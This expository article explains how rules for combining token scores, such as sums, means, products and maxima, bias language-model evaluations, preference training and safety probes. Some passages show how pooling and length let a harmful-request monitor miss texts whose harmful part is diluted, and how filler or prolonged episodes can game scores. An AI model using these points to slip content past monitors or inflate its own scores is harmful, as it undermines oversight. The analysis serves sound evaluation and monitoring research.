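# How turning token scores into one score per response distorts alignment measurements

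## Token scores and the rules that combine them

Language models process text in small units called tokens, and many measurements of these models start from one number per token. Researchers may use these numbers to estimate how much probability a model assigns to an answer, how good a worked solution is, or whether a conversation contains a request for help with a cyberattack. Each number is called a *token score*, even when it covers a whole step of reasoning. Researchers usually need a single number to draw a conclusion, so they use an *aggregation rule* to combine the token scores into a *sequence score*. The rule may add, average or multiply the token scores, or keep only the smallest, largest or last. The choice of rule matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because evaluations, training methods and monitors in that field mostly compare sequence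 scores.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested subject-verb agreement by giving small language models the beginnings of English sentences and comparing the scores of the singular and plural verb forms. A model passes an item if the correct form scores higher. For some verbs the two forms differ in length: *admire* is one token for these models, and *admires* is two. When Michaelov and Arnett added up the token scores for these verbs, the models appeared to learn agreement, ending training better at both singular and plural subjects. When they averaged the same scores, the two-token singular always scored higher after the early stages of training, so the models failed every item with a plural subject.

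Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a plural subject *admire* has a score of −4 and the two tokens of *admires* have scores of −5 and −0.5. Summing gives *admires* −5.5, so *admire* scores higher and the model passes. Averaging gives *admires* −2.75, so *admires* scores higher and the model fails. The last token of a word is often easy to predict from the first, and its high score raises the word's average.

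### How a model scores a token

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. A token's *log-probability* is the logarithm of its probability.

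An evaluator can score an answer without having the model generate any text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The evaluator appends the answer to the question, drops the final token (nothing after it needs predicting) and runs the model once on the result. The model outputs a distribution over the next token at every position, so this single pass gives the score of each token in the answer, which is its log-probability.

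### Four kinds of token score

Log-probabilities are never positive, because no probability exceeds one. A score of zero would mean that the model was certain of the token.

A *log-ratio* is a token's log-probability under a trained model minus its log-probability under a reference model, often the same model before the training in question. It is positive where training made the token more likely and negative where training made it less likely. It cannot be positive for every token in the vocabulary at a given position, because each model's probabilities add up to one. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar score that uses only one model. It subtracts the log-probability of an answer without the question from its log-probability with the question, and it can also be positive or negative.

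Step rewards come from *process reward models* (PRMs), which score each step of a worked solution. The range of these scores depends on the model. In *TrajSelector* (2025), a step's score is the predicted probability that the step is right, so it lies between 0 and 1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compares classifiers of this kind with reward models that can return any real number, including negative ones.

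The remaining kind of score comes from a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and usually adds a constant. The output can be positive or negative. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) want outputs above zero for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks and below zero for harmless ones. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, can convert the output to a number between 0 and 1.

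### The basic rules

A text with n tokens has token scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The table applies each rule to a textbook example. In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) score the sentence "I want English food" with a model that predicts each word from only the preceding one. The probabilities of the four words and the end-of-sentence symbol are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68.

| Rule | Formula | On the probabilities | On their logarithms |
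|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ | 1.76 | −10.39 |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | 0.000031 | not meaningful |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.352 | −2.08 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.125 | undefined |
| Minimum | smallest of s₁, …, sₙ | 0.0011 | −6.81 |
| Maximum | largest of s₁, …, sₙ | 0.68 | −0.39 |
| Last | sₙ | 0.68 | −0.39 |

Two pairs of entries belong together. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

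s₁ × … × sₙ = exp(log s₁ + … + log sₙ),

and exp(−10.39) is indeed 0.000031. Taking the n-th root of a product divides its logarithm by n, so

(s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) = exp((log s₁ + … + log sₙ) / n),

and exp(−2.08) is 0.125. *LUMOS* (2026) uses this second identity to score candidate answers. An "average" of log-probabilities therefore corresponds to the geometric mean of the probabilities, which here is about a third of their ordinary mean. The one improbable word, *English* after *want*, accounts for most of the gap. Programs work with logarithms for a practical reason as well, which Jurafsky and Martin give: a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

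The sign of the scores limits which rules can combine them. Multiplying scores makes sense when they lie between 0 and 1, but two strongly negative probe outputs multiply to a large positive number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* therefore multiplies step scores from classifier-type reward models and takes the minimum for reward models whose scores are unrestricted.

Some rules correct for length, but more weakly than dividing by n. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) tests one from machine translation, which divides the summed log-probability by ((5 + n)/6)^0.6. Other rules average the scores of selected tokens only, or weight tokens unequally, sometimes with weights that the model learns.

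*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) calls the rule that combines scores a reducer, and distinguishes it from the scorer, which produces the step scores, and the selector, which picks a winner. Researchers who work on probes use the term *pooling* for two operations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses mean pooling to score every token and then average the scores. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes pooling the activations before classifying them. With a linear probe and a mean, the order makes no difference, because the average of the outputs equals the output on the average activation. The order does matter with a maximum, because the largest value in each dimension of the activations may come from a different token, in which case the combined vector doesn't match any token in the text.

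### Rankings, thresholds and training signals

Changing the rule that combines token scores can change how texts rank, even when the token scores stay the same. Zheng took 500 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, with 32 candidate solutions per question and step scores from a reward model in the Qwen family. The product and the geometric mean chose different solutions on 121 of the GSM8K questions and 216 of the MATH-500 questions. They would have ranked the candidates identically if all had the same number of steps. The number of correct answers was nearly the same under both rules. Each led to 447 on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 the product led to 372 and the geometric mean to 369. On most of the questions where the rules disagreed (107 and 149 respectively), both chosen solutions reached the right answer. The choice of rule therefore made little difference to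 final answers in this experiment, but it matters to anyone who uses the selected reasoning.

Two rankings can also agree closely overall but differ at the top, so a researcher who trains on the top-ranked examples gets different data depending on the ranking. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) ranks candidate training examples by a summed and a per-token version of the same score. For examples of malicious responses, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.952, but the top examples averaged 42.3 in length in the summed ranking and 35.8 in the per-token ranking.

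The usual measure of how well a score ranks examples is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example, say a harmful request, scores higher than a randomly drawn negative example, a harmless request, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.5, harmless requests tend to score above harmful ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so taking the logarithm of every sequence score, for example, leaves it unchanged.

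Pooling can affect AUROC more than the probe's location in the model does. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 over 20 domains for a probe that reads the last token. Taking the maximum instead gave 0.885, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. Averaging over the response alone gave 0.932. Moving the probe to another site inside the model changed the result by only about 0.004.

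AUROC involves no threshold, but a working monitor needs one to decide whether to flag a text. The *false positive rate* is the share of negative texts that the monitor flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of positive texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate but raises the second. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold on validation data by minimizing a weighted mix of the two rates, with more weight on false positives.

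A threshold that suits one rule may not suit another. Suppose a probe returns −2, −1, 3 and −2 on a four-token text, and the monitor flags any text that scores above zero. The monitor passes the text if it uses the mean, which is −0.5, but flags it if it uses the maximum, which is 3. The maximum is never below the mean, so switching from mean to maximum at a fixed threshold can add flags but never remove them. False negatives therefore fall or stay the same, and false positives rise or stay the same, even if the probe is no better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. The definition of an error rate may also include the rule. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) defines the false negative rate as the share of harmful texts whose highest smoothed token score stays below the threshold. Averaging the same scores could give a different rate.

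When the training objective rewards a higher sequence score, the rule also determines how strongly training pushes up each token score. Under a sum, a small change in any token score changes the sequence score by the same amount. Under a mean of n token scores, it changes the sequence score by 1/n of that amount. With the minimum, training pushes up only the lowest token score, and with the last-token rule, only the final one. With a product of positive scores, each score's weight is the product of all the others, so the lowest score gets the strongest push.

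A model can therefore satisfy an averaged objective and still assign probabilities in the opposite order. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about training on mean log-probabilities when responses differ in length. For example, a ten-token response that averages −1 per token has a better mean than a two-token response that averages −2. But the longer response has a summed log-probability of −10, compared with −4 for the shorter one, so the model is about 400 times more likely to produce the shorter response.

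### What a normalized score means

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole string, because by the chain rule the string's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Michaelov and Arnett therefore call the sum the "true" log-probability of the sequence. If the evaluator leaves out the end symbol, however, the sum is the log-probability that the model's output *begins* with the string. Jurafsky and Martin note that without an end symbol the probabilities add up to one separately for each length, so they don't form a single distribution over all sentences.

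*Length normalization*, dividing the sum by the number of tokens, characters or bytes, produces scores that do not form a probability distribution. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) adds that the scores do not sum to one over all sequences. In a toy model whose vocabulary contains only the letter *a* and an end symbol, each with probability 1/2 at every position, the possible strings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 1/2 for every string, so these means add up to infinity. Bakman and colleagues point out that dividing each score by the total of all scores would produce a real distribution, but in this toy model the total is finite only if length is capped.

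Biderman and colleagues explain that the raw sum often favours the shortest answer because each extra token adds another negative log-probability. Some normalization is therefore reasonable when an evaluator wants to know which of several answers the model treats as best supported, and the answers differ in length for reasons unrelated to their truth. But the raw sum already measures which verb form the model would write next, and Michaelov and Arnett judge the per-token average "too strong" a correction for that purpose.

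The standard language-model training objective gives no reason to prefer the average for comparing answers of different lengths. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) observes that this training minimizes the mean negative log-probability per token. But the number of tokens in a fixed training corpus is constant, so dividing the corpus total by it does not change which model fits best. Two answers of different lengths are divided by different numbers, which can change which answer scores higher.

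The choice of divisor also needs justifying. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* points out that two models may give every string the same probability and still differ in their per-token scores, because they split the text into tokens differently. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this. Equal weighting also assumes that every token matters equally to the answer. In "Mars is known as the Red Planet", Bakman and colleagues want the word that answers the question to count for more than the words around it.

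The purpose of the score can matter more than a small gain in accuracy. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and mean as ways to combine step scores. The mean was slightly more accurate, but the default is the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. This reason is strong when the goal is a valid proof, but weaker when only the final answer counts, since a response can contain a flawed step and still reach the correct answer.

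## How length enters sums, averages and extremes

Suppose a model gives the following log-probabilities to the tokens of three candidate answers. The sum ranks A first, the mean ranks B first and the minimum ranks C first.

| Answer | Token scores | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −2, −0.5, −0.5 | 4 | **−4.0** | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| B | −1, −2.5, then eight of −0.25 | 10 | −5.5 | **−0.55** | −2.5 |
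| C | six of −1.2 | 6 | −7.2 | −1.2 | **−1.2** |

A is the answer the model is most likely to write, about 4.5 times as likely as B. B has the most predictable tokens on average, because its last eight are easy to predict and raise its mean from −1.75 to −0.55. Those same eight tokens lower B's sum by two points. C scores poorly on both the sum and the mean, but its least likely token has a probability of at least 0.30, compared with 0.14 in A and 0.08 in B.

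### Sums follow the sign of the average score

The sum of n token scores is n times their average. If texts of every length have the same average score m, the expected sum is n × m, so longer texts tend to have higher sums when m is positive and lower sums when m is negative. When m is zero, length doesn't affect the expected sum, but long texts still reach more extreme sums in both directions.

When token scores are negative, a longer text can still have the higher sum if its average is close enough to zero to offset the extra tokens. B is two and a half times as long as A, so its average would have to be above −0.4 for its sum to exceed A's.

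Under a sum, zero separates token scores that favor long texts from those that favor short ones, because a text that has ended collects no further score. Adding a constant c to every token score changes the sum for a text of n tokens by c × n, which can reverse a ranking that favored short texts. The constant term in a linear probe can therefore change how texts rank under a sum, but not under a mean or a maximum.

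Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent collects a reward at each step until the episode ends. They studied agents that learn to imitate an expert, with rewards from a classifier trained to tell the two apart. One common reward formula is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. In their example, the expert reaches a goal in two moves, but the agent can go back after the first move and repeat it before finishing. With their reward values (about 0.3 for the first move, 0.48 for the last and nothing for going back, discounted by 1% per step), the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, which encourages the agent to end the episode early. A formula that allows both signs can also fail. Early in training, the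 classifier can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to finish early. Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state after the end, so that stopping is no longer worth zero by default.

### Log-ratios can favour either length

Summed log-probabilities tend to favour short answers. Summed log-ratios can favour short or long answers, because the average log-ratio can be positive or negative depending on who wrote the text.

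If the reference model gives *yes* and *no* a probability of 0.5 each at some position, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratio is 0.47 for *yes* and −0.92 for *no*. When the trained model generates the text, the log-ratio averages 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. When the reference model generates it, the average is −0.22. Over 100 such positions, the expected sums are about 19 and −22.

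These signs hold for any pair of models that differ. On text sampled from the trained model, the expected log-ratio at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its predictions from the reference model's, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is never negative. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) proves that the expected log-ratio of a whole text equals the expected sum of these divergences, even when length varies. Summed log-ratios therefore tend to rise with length on the trained model's text and, by the same argument with the roles exchanged, to fall with length on the reference model's text. On text by people or a third model, they can rise or fall.

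This resolves most of a disagreement over direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. DPO's implicit reward for a response is a constant times its summed log-ratio, which is the trained model's log-probability minus the reference model's. Both log-probabilities fall with length. At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so every log-ratio is zero and length has no effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the raw sum can favour shorter responses because longer ones have lower log-probabilities, but that reasoning fits a sum of log-probabilities, not a sum of log-ratios.

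In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the sum favours long answers. They sampled 32 solutions to one competition problem from the reasoning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and tracked the running sum of log-ratios against a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The sum rose with the number of tokens in all 32 cases, and longer solutions tended to finish higher. This rise is expected from the KL argument, because the trained model wrote the solutions. Yang and colleagues add that wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than right ones, which would make the sum a poor guide to correctness. A single problem is thin evidence of how often that happens, but the sum should rise with length on other problems too.

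*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training distribution, but that length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward on answers the trained model wrote. The paper attributes this to the new answers being unlike the training data. The sign of the average log-ratio may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference, since other writers supplied the training answers. An explicit length penalty shortens the outputs but doesn't remove the correlation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports, from the same experiments, that length still explained 19–37% of the variance on the trained model's answers in 11 of 12 penalized settings.

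DPO compares two sums, so the signs of both averages matter. If the preferred response has n₁ tokens with average log-ratio m₁, and the rejected one has n₂ tokens with average m₂, the gap between their sums is

n₁m₁ − n₂m₂.

*Limite 1B* (2026) objects that this gap grows with the number of tokens. With averages of 0.02 and 0.01, it is 0.5 for two 50-token responses and 5 for two 500-token responses. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter. They are right if both averages are positive. But DPO can also lower the probability of preferred responses (likelihood displacement), which *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) connects to the form of the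 implicit reward. The preferred response's average, m₁, is then negative, and lengthening that response makes the gap smaller.

The same positive log-ratios favour short texts when they are subtracted as a penalty. Many training methods subtract β times the KL divergence to keep the model close to a reference. *Distill Where the Student Goes* points out that summing this penalty over tokens makes its effective strength β times the length, which can push the model towards short outputs. Its own method averages the divergence over tokens instead.

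A sum is the right rule when each token adds new evidence and the total matters. For example, to decide which of two models wrote a text, an investigator should add up the log-ratios. Each one measures the evidence a token adds beyond the tokens before it, and a longer text should give a more decisive score because it contains more evidence. Probe outputs don't necessarily add new evidence at each token. If a probe gives ten neighbouring tokens high scores because of one suspicious phrase, a sum counts the phrase ten times.

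Averaging also changes what a training method optimizes. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that length normalization significantly lowered its method's scores on two chat-quality benchmarks, and explains that the normalized objective maximizes reward per token at the expense of total reward. Normalization also weakened the constant that keeps the model near its reference, so the switch from summing to averaging may not be the only cause of the drop.

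### Length penalties in machine translation, 2016–2019

The standard corrections for summed log-probabilities come from earlier translation systems. These systems used beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the best-scoring ones at each step. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes three successive corrections: dividing the sum by the length n, dividing by n^α with α usually between 0.6 and 0.7, and dividing by ((5 + n)/6)^α. The last formula ranks A above B in the opening example when α is below about 0.62.

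Google's researchers measured translation quality on an English–French development set with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Length normalization alone raised the score from 30.3 to as much as 31.2. Without length normalization, a penalty for leaving parts of the source untranslated raised it from 30.3 to 31.4, so part of the problem with short outputs was that they left out content.

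Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, showed how severe the preference for short outputs can be. When they widened the search in a Russian–English system from 10 candidates to 1,000, BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. An empty translation loses points only for the end symbol. In one of their examples it lost 10.1 points, and the correct translation had already lost more than that by its third step. A narrow search discards the empty candidate early, while a wide one keeps it long enough for it to finish with the highest score. At the widest setting, dividing by length raised BLEU to 25.3, and adding a fixed reward for each word raised it to 25.7. The word reward raises the average token score by a constant. In the opening example, any reward above 0.25 per token would put B ahead of A.

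In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) replaced beam search with an exact search on an English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. Those systems are obsolete, but the formulas are still in use. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) used Google's length normalization to judge the quality of sampled answers.

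### Products and minimums

A product of scores between 0 and 1 shrinks exponentially as steps accumulate. A 300-token response whose log-probabilities average −1 has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰.

Length affects products even in short solutions. Suppose a process reward model scores a five-step solution at 0.95 on four steps and 0.5 on the other, and a 20-step solution at 0.95 on every step. The products are 0.407 and 0.358, so the solution with the doubtful step ranks higher. The geometric mean reverses the order (0.84 against 0.95), and so does the minimum (0.5 against 0.95). Under the product, a solution that scores 0.95 on every step ranks below the five-step solution once it has 18 or more steps.

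Whether the product is wrong here depends on what 0.95 means. If each score is the true probability that a step is right, given that the earlier steps are right, then the product is the probability that the whole solution has no errors. Twenty steps with a 5% risk each are more likely to contain an error than four such steps plus one with a 50% risk. But if 0.95 is just the highest score the reward model tends to give a sound step, the product penalizes the longer solution only for its length.

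The minimum avoids this compounding, but it also falls with length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a low score. For independent scores from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), the expected minimum is about −1.54 for 10 scores, −2.51 for 100 and −3.24 for 1,000. This drift slows as length grows, unlike that of a sum, but it can still determine which of two responses scores lower. If the step scores of a 10-step and a 40-step solution all come independently from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, the longer solution has the lower minimum 80% of the time, because it contains 40 of the 50 scores.

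Correlation between the scores in a text reduces the drift. Scores are correlated when some texts score higher throughout than others. If every pair of scores in a text has a correlation of 0.5, the expected minimum of 1,000 standard normal scores is about −2.29, compared with −3.24 if they are independent. With perfect correlation, all the scores in a text are equal, so length doesn't affect the minimum.

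The minimum suits a text that is only as good as its weakest part, such as a proof, provided the scores are accurate enough that the lowest one marks a real flaw. With noisy scores, a long, correct proof will often have a lower minimum than a short proof with a small gap.

### Maximums and false alarms

The maximum token score tends to rise with response length, just as the minimum tends to fall. The maximum is the natural choice for a monitor that has to catch a single alarming passage, however much harmless text surrounds it. The rise with length becomes a problem when the monitor compares the maximum with a fixed threshold.

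Let p be the chance that one harmless token scores above the threshold. If the scores are independent, all n tokens of a harmless text stay below it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the false alarm rate for the text is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.00001, or one token in 100,000, the monitor flags 1% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens it flags 9.5%, and at 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, it flags 63%. A developer who tested this monitor only on short chats would badly underestimate its false alarm rate on long documents.

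To hold the rate at 1% for 100,000 tokens, p has to fall to about one in ten million. If scores are normally distributed, the threshold must rise from 4.26 to 5.20 standard deviations above the average. That is a modest increase for a text a hundred times longer, but the higher threshold misses any harmful passage whose highest score falls between the two.

Quach and colleagues use the same formula where exceeding the bar is desirable, because they want a language model to produce at least one acceptable answer. They start from a toy case in which each attempt succeeds with the same known probability. If that probability is 0.3, nine attempts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. They then abandon the toy case, partly because real samples are not independent.

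Tokens are even less independent, since neighbours share most of their context and a probe tends to react to whole phrases. Suppose scores rise and fall together in blocks of 50. A text of 100,000 tokens then has 2,000 independent chances of a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate per text drops from 63% to 2%. The average number of tokens above the threshold is still one per text, but they now occur in blocks of 50 in about 2% of texts. The formula that assumes independence is therefore best treated as a pessimistic estimate when scores are positively correlated. Real texts also differ in how close their scores come to the threshold. A harmless security manual may score just below it for many pages, so a value of p measured on ordinary chats is a poor guide to how often such manuals trigger the monitor.

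### Averages

The mean token score does not inherently rise or fall with text length. If the token scores in a text are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and texts of all lengths have the same distribution of scores, then the expected mean is the same at every length. Real tokens are not fully exchangeable, because later ones are often easier to predict, but the mean still depends far less on length than a sum does.

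The mean score varies less across longer texts. If token scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the mean of n scores has standard deviation σ/√n. Suppose the token scores in harmless texts are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. A monitor that flags any text whose mean score is above zero would flag 16% of harmless texts with nine tokens but only 0.04% of those with 100 tokens.

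Longer texts make the monitor more reliable in this case, but they can also make it fail more consistently. Suppose harmful texts average −0.5 because only a small part of each one is harmful. The monitor catches 31% of those with nine tokens, since chance variation pushes some means above the threshold of zero, but only 5% of those with 100 tokens. The extra tokens bring the mean closer to its expected value, which is below the threshold.

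Correlation limits how far the spread can shrink. If every pair of scores in a text has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below ρσ². With σ = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the mean stays above 0.95 however long the text becomes. At 100 tokens the monitor then flags about 16% of harmless texts instead of 0.04%. A developer who assumed independent tokens would expect hundreds of times fewer false alarms than the monitor produces.

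The mean is the right rule for questions about typical quality, such as overall fluency, where length should not count for or against a text. But rankings by the mean need care at the extremes. If 1,000 texts of 10 tokens and 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens all have independent normal token scores from the same distribution, the means of the short texts have ten times the standard deviation of the long texts' means. The top 300 and bottom 300 texts would then almost certainly all be short. A researcher who inspected only the highest-scoring texts could easily conclude that short texts are better.

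## How filler, token position and tokenization move an average

Dividing a summed score by the number of tokens removes the effect of length only if the extra tokens in a longer response score about the same as the others. They often score higher, because longer responses tend to contain more stock phrases, word endings and text that comes late in the response, all of which language models predict well.

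### Filler

Suppose a text has n tokens with a mean score of u, and someone appends m filler tokens with a mean score of f. The new mean is (nu + mf)/(n + m), so the mean changes by

m(f − u)/(n + m),

while the sum changes by mf. Filler raises the sum if f is above zero, and it raises the mean if f is above u. With log-probabilities, filler can therefore never raise the sum, but it raises the mean whenever it is more predictable than the answer it joins.

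If a four-token answer has a mean log-probability of −1.0, adding six tokens of −0.05 each, such as a routine closing phrase, raises the mean to −0.43. The sum falls only from −4.0 to −4.3. The geometric mean probability per token rises from 0.37 to 0.65, although the probabilities of the four tokens that answer the question haven't changed.

Filler raises the mean of a short answer more than that of a long one, so ending both answers with the same phrase can reverse their ranking. If a 20-token answer has a mean of −0.8 and a four-token answer has a mean of −1.0, the longer answer ranks higher. Adding the same six filler tokens to each changes the means to −0.63 and −0.43, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The difference between their summed scores stays at 12.

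Filler with log-ratios close to zero lowers a positive mean and raises a negative one, so good and bad responses look more alike. The formula assumes that the filler comes last. Filler at the start of a response changes the context for every later token and may change their scores.

### What remains after division

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how much uncertainty scores still depend on answer length after being divided by it. They tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on eight translation datasets, and two of the models on news summaries (XSum) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They defined uncertainty as the negative summed or mean log-probability and, for each model and dataset, fitted a straight line relating it to answer length.

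In all 24 translation tests, uncertainty rose with length when token scores were summed and fell with length when they were averaged, although two of the falls were small enough to be chance. In translation the fall was usually much weaker than the rise, but on XSum it was stronger. For Llama 3.1 8B on XSum, the slope was +0.142 with the sum and −0.261 with the mean.

A score that changes with length can still be accurate, since longer answers may really be better or worse. Translation quality depended little on length, so most of the trend in translation scores is bias. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell as its answers got longer, but its mean-based uncertainty also fell (slope −0.109) when it should have risen. Its sum-based uncertainty rose (slope +0.418), which is the right direction.

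*TokUR* (2025) found a similar pattern when it used log-likelihoods to detect incorrect solutions on three mathematics datasets. Dividing by length lowered the AUROC, and a baseline that ranked solutions by length alone, with shorter ones trusted more, was competitive on all three. The summed log-likelihood may therefore do well on such problems partly because it measures length, and harder problems need longer solutions. That advantage would disappear on a task where long answers are no more likely to be wrong than short ones.

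Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by subtracting the uncertainty that a fitted line predicts for an answer of that length. Where quality also depends on length, they add that trend back, which requires some graded answers. They judge the scores by how much the remaining answers improve when the most uncertain ones are rejected, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On GSM8K, the correction improved the mean's result from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B, but barely changed the sum's. A fitted line removes only the average trend in the data behind it, so it doesn't protect against a model that learns to add a new kind of filler.

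### Later tokens

Each token gives the model more context for the next, so later tokens are usually easier to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) measured this with Qwen-2.5-3B, which wrote 100 answers to each of 1,500 mathematics and reasoning problems. After position 20, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens. It also rose within sentences, by about 0.08 for every five tokens after the last full stop or similar mark. The first few tokens also had high scores despite having less context, because answers tend to begin with common phrases.

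A trend of 0.15 per ten tokens has a large effect on the mean. If scores start at −1.5 and rise at that rate, a 50-token text has a mean of −1.13 and a 100-token text has a mean of −0.76. The trend can't continue much past 100 tokens, because the scores have almost reached zero by then.

Part of the measured rise may come from averaging different sets of answers at different positions. Only answers with at least 200 tokens contribute to the average at position 200, and those may have been more predictable from the start. Correcting for a token's position in both the answer and the sentence raised the accuracy of the selected answers only slightly, from 61.0% to 62.4%, as judged by another language model.

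### Long reasoning steps look better

Token position within a sentence had larger effects in a study of training data. Developers often teach a model to reason by training it on solutions that stronger models have written. One way to choose solutions is to keep those with the highest mean log-probability under the model being trained, on the theory that they suit it best. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* that this method favours solutions with long steps, where a step is roughly a sentence.

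They collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four models: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b. Nearly all the solutions were correct. They computed the log-probabilities with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and each selection method kept five solutions per problem. The selected solutions had longer steps than the rejected ones under all four methods, including one based on the entropy of the model's predictions.

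Wang and colleagues trace this to the first token of each step, which is hard to predict because the reasoning can go in several directions there. If the first token scores a and the others average b, a step of L tokens has a mean of

b + (a − b)/L.

Since a is lower than b, the mean rises with L. In one of the paper's examples, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" has a mean of −2.15, and its first token scores −6.69. A 67-token step that also begins with "But again" has a mean of −0.41, even though its first token scores −5.48.

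The first token explains only a third of the gap between these two steps. Without it, the means would be about −1.51 and −0.33. The second token of the short step also has a low score, −4.38, so it would be more accurate to attribute the gap to the opening of the step than to its first token alone.

Local LP, an existing alternative, averages the scores within each step and then averages the step means. This doesn't solve the problem, because long steps still have higher means. Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. The simpler one leaves out the first token of every step. The other fits a regression to estimate how a solution's mean depends on the share of its tokens that begin a step, and subtracts that effect. The fitted coefficient was −0.68, so shortening steps from 20 tokens to 10 lowers a solution's mean by 0.034. This small difference can matter when solutions to the same problem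 have similar scores.

Wang and colleagues then trained four models on data selected from this dataset and a second one. Compared with Local LP, leaving out first tokens raised the average benchmark score by 6.28 points and the regression raised it by 9.08. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on two mathematics benchmarks after training on 4,000 solutions from the first dataset.

| Solutions kept for training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
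|---|---|---|
| Highest mean log-probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Highest average of step means (Local LP) | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| Random | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Longest | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| Highest mean without first tokens | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| Highest mean after regression | 30.8% | 80.0% |
| Lowest mean after regression | 28.3% | 77.4% |

Selecting by the mean was worse than selecting at random. After the regression, even the lowest-scoring solutions made better training data than a random sample. Most of the improvement over the plain mean therefore came from avoiding the bad solutions selected by the mean, and only a little came from identifying good ones.

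Step length may not be the only reason for those bad choices. Solutions from the DeepSeek model had longer steps than the others, but their average scores were also higher at every response length. The small model may have scored them higher because their style was closer to the text it was trained on. Wang and colleagues note that the plain methods drew too heavily on a single source, while their own drew more evenly on all four.

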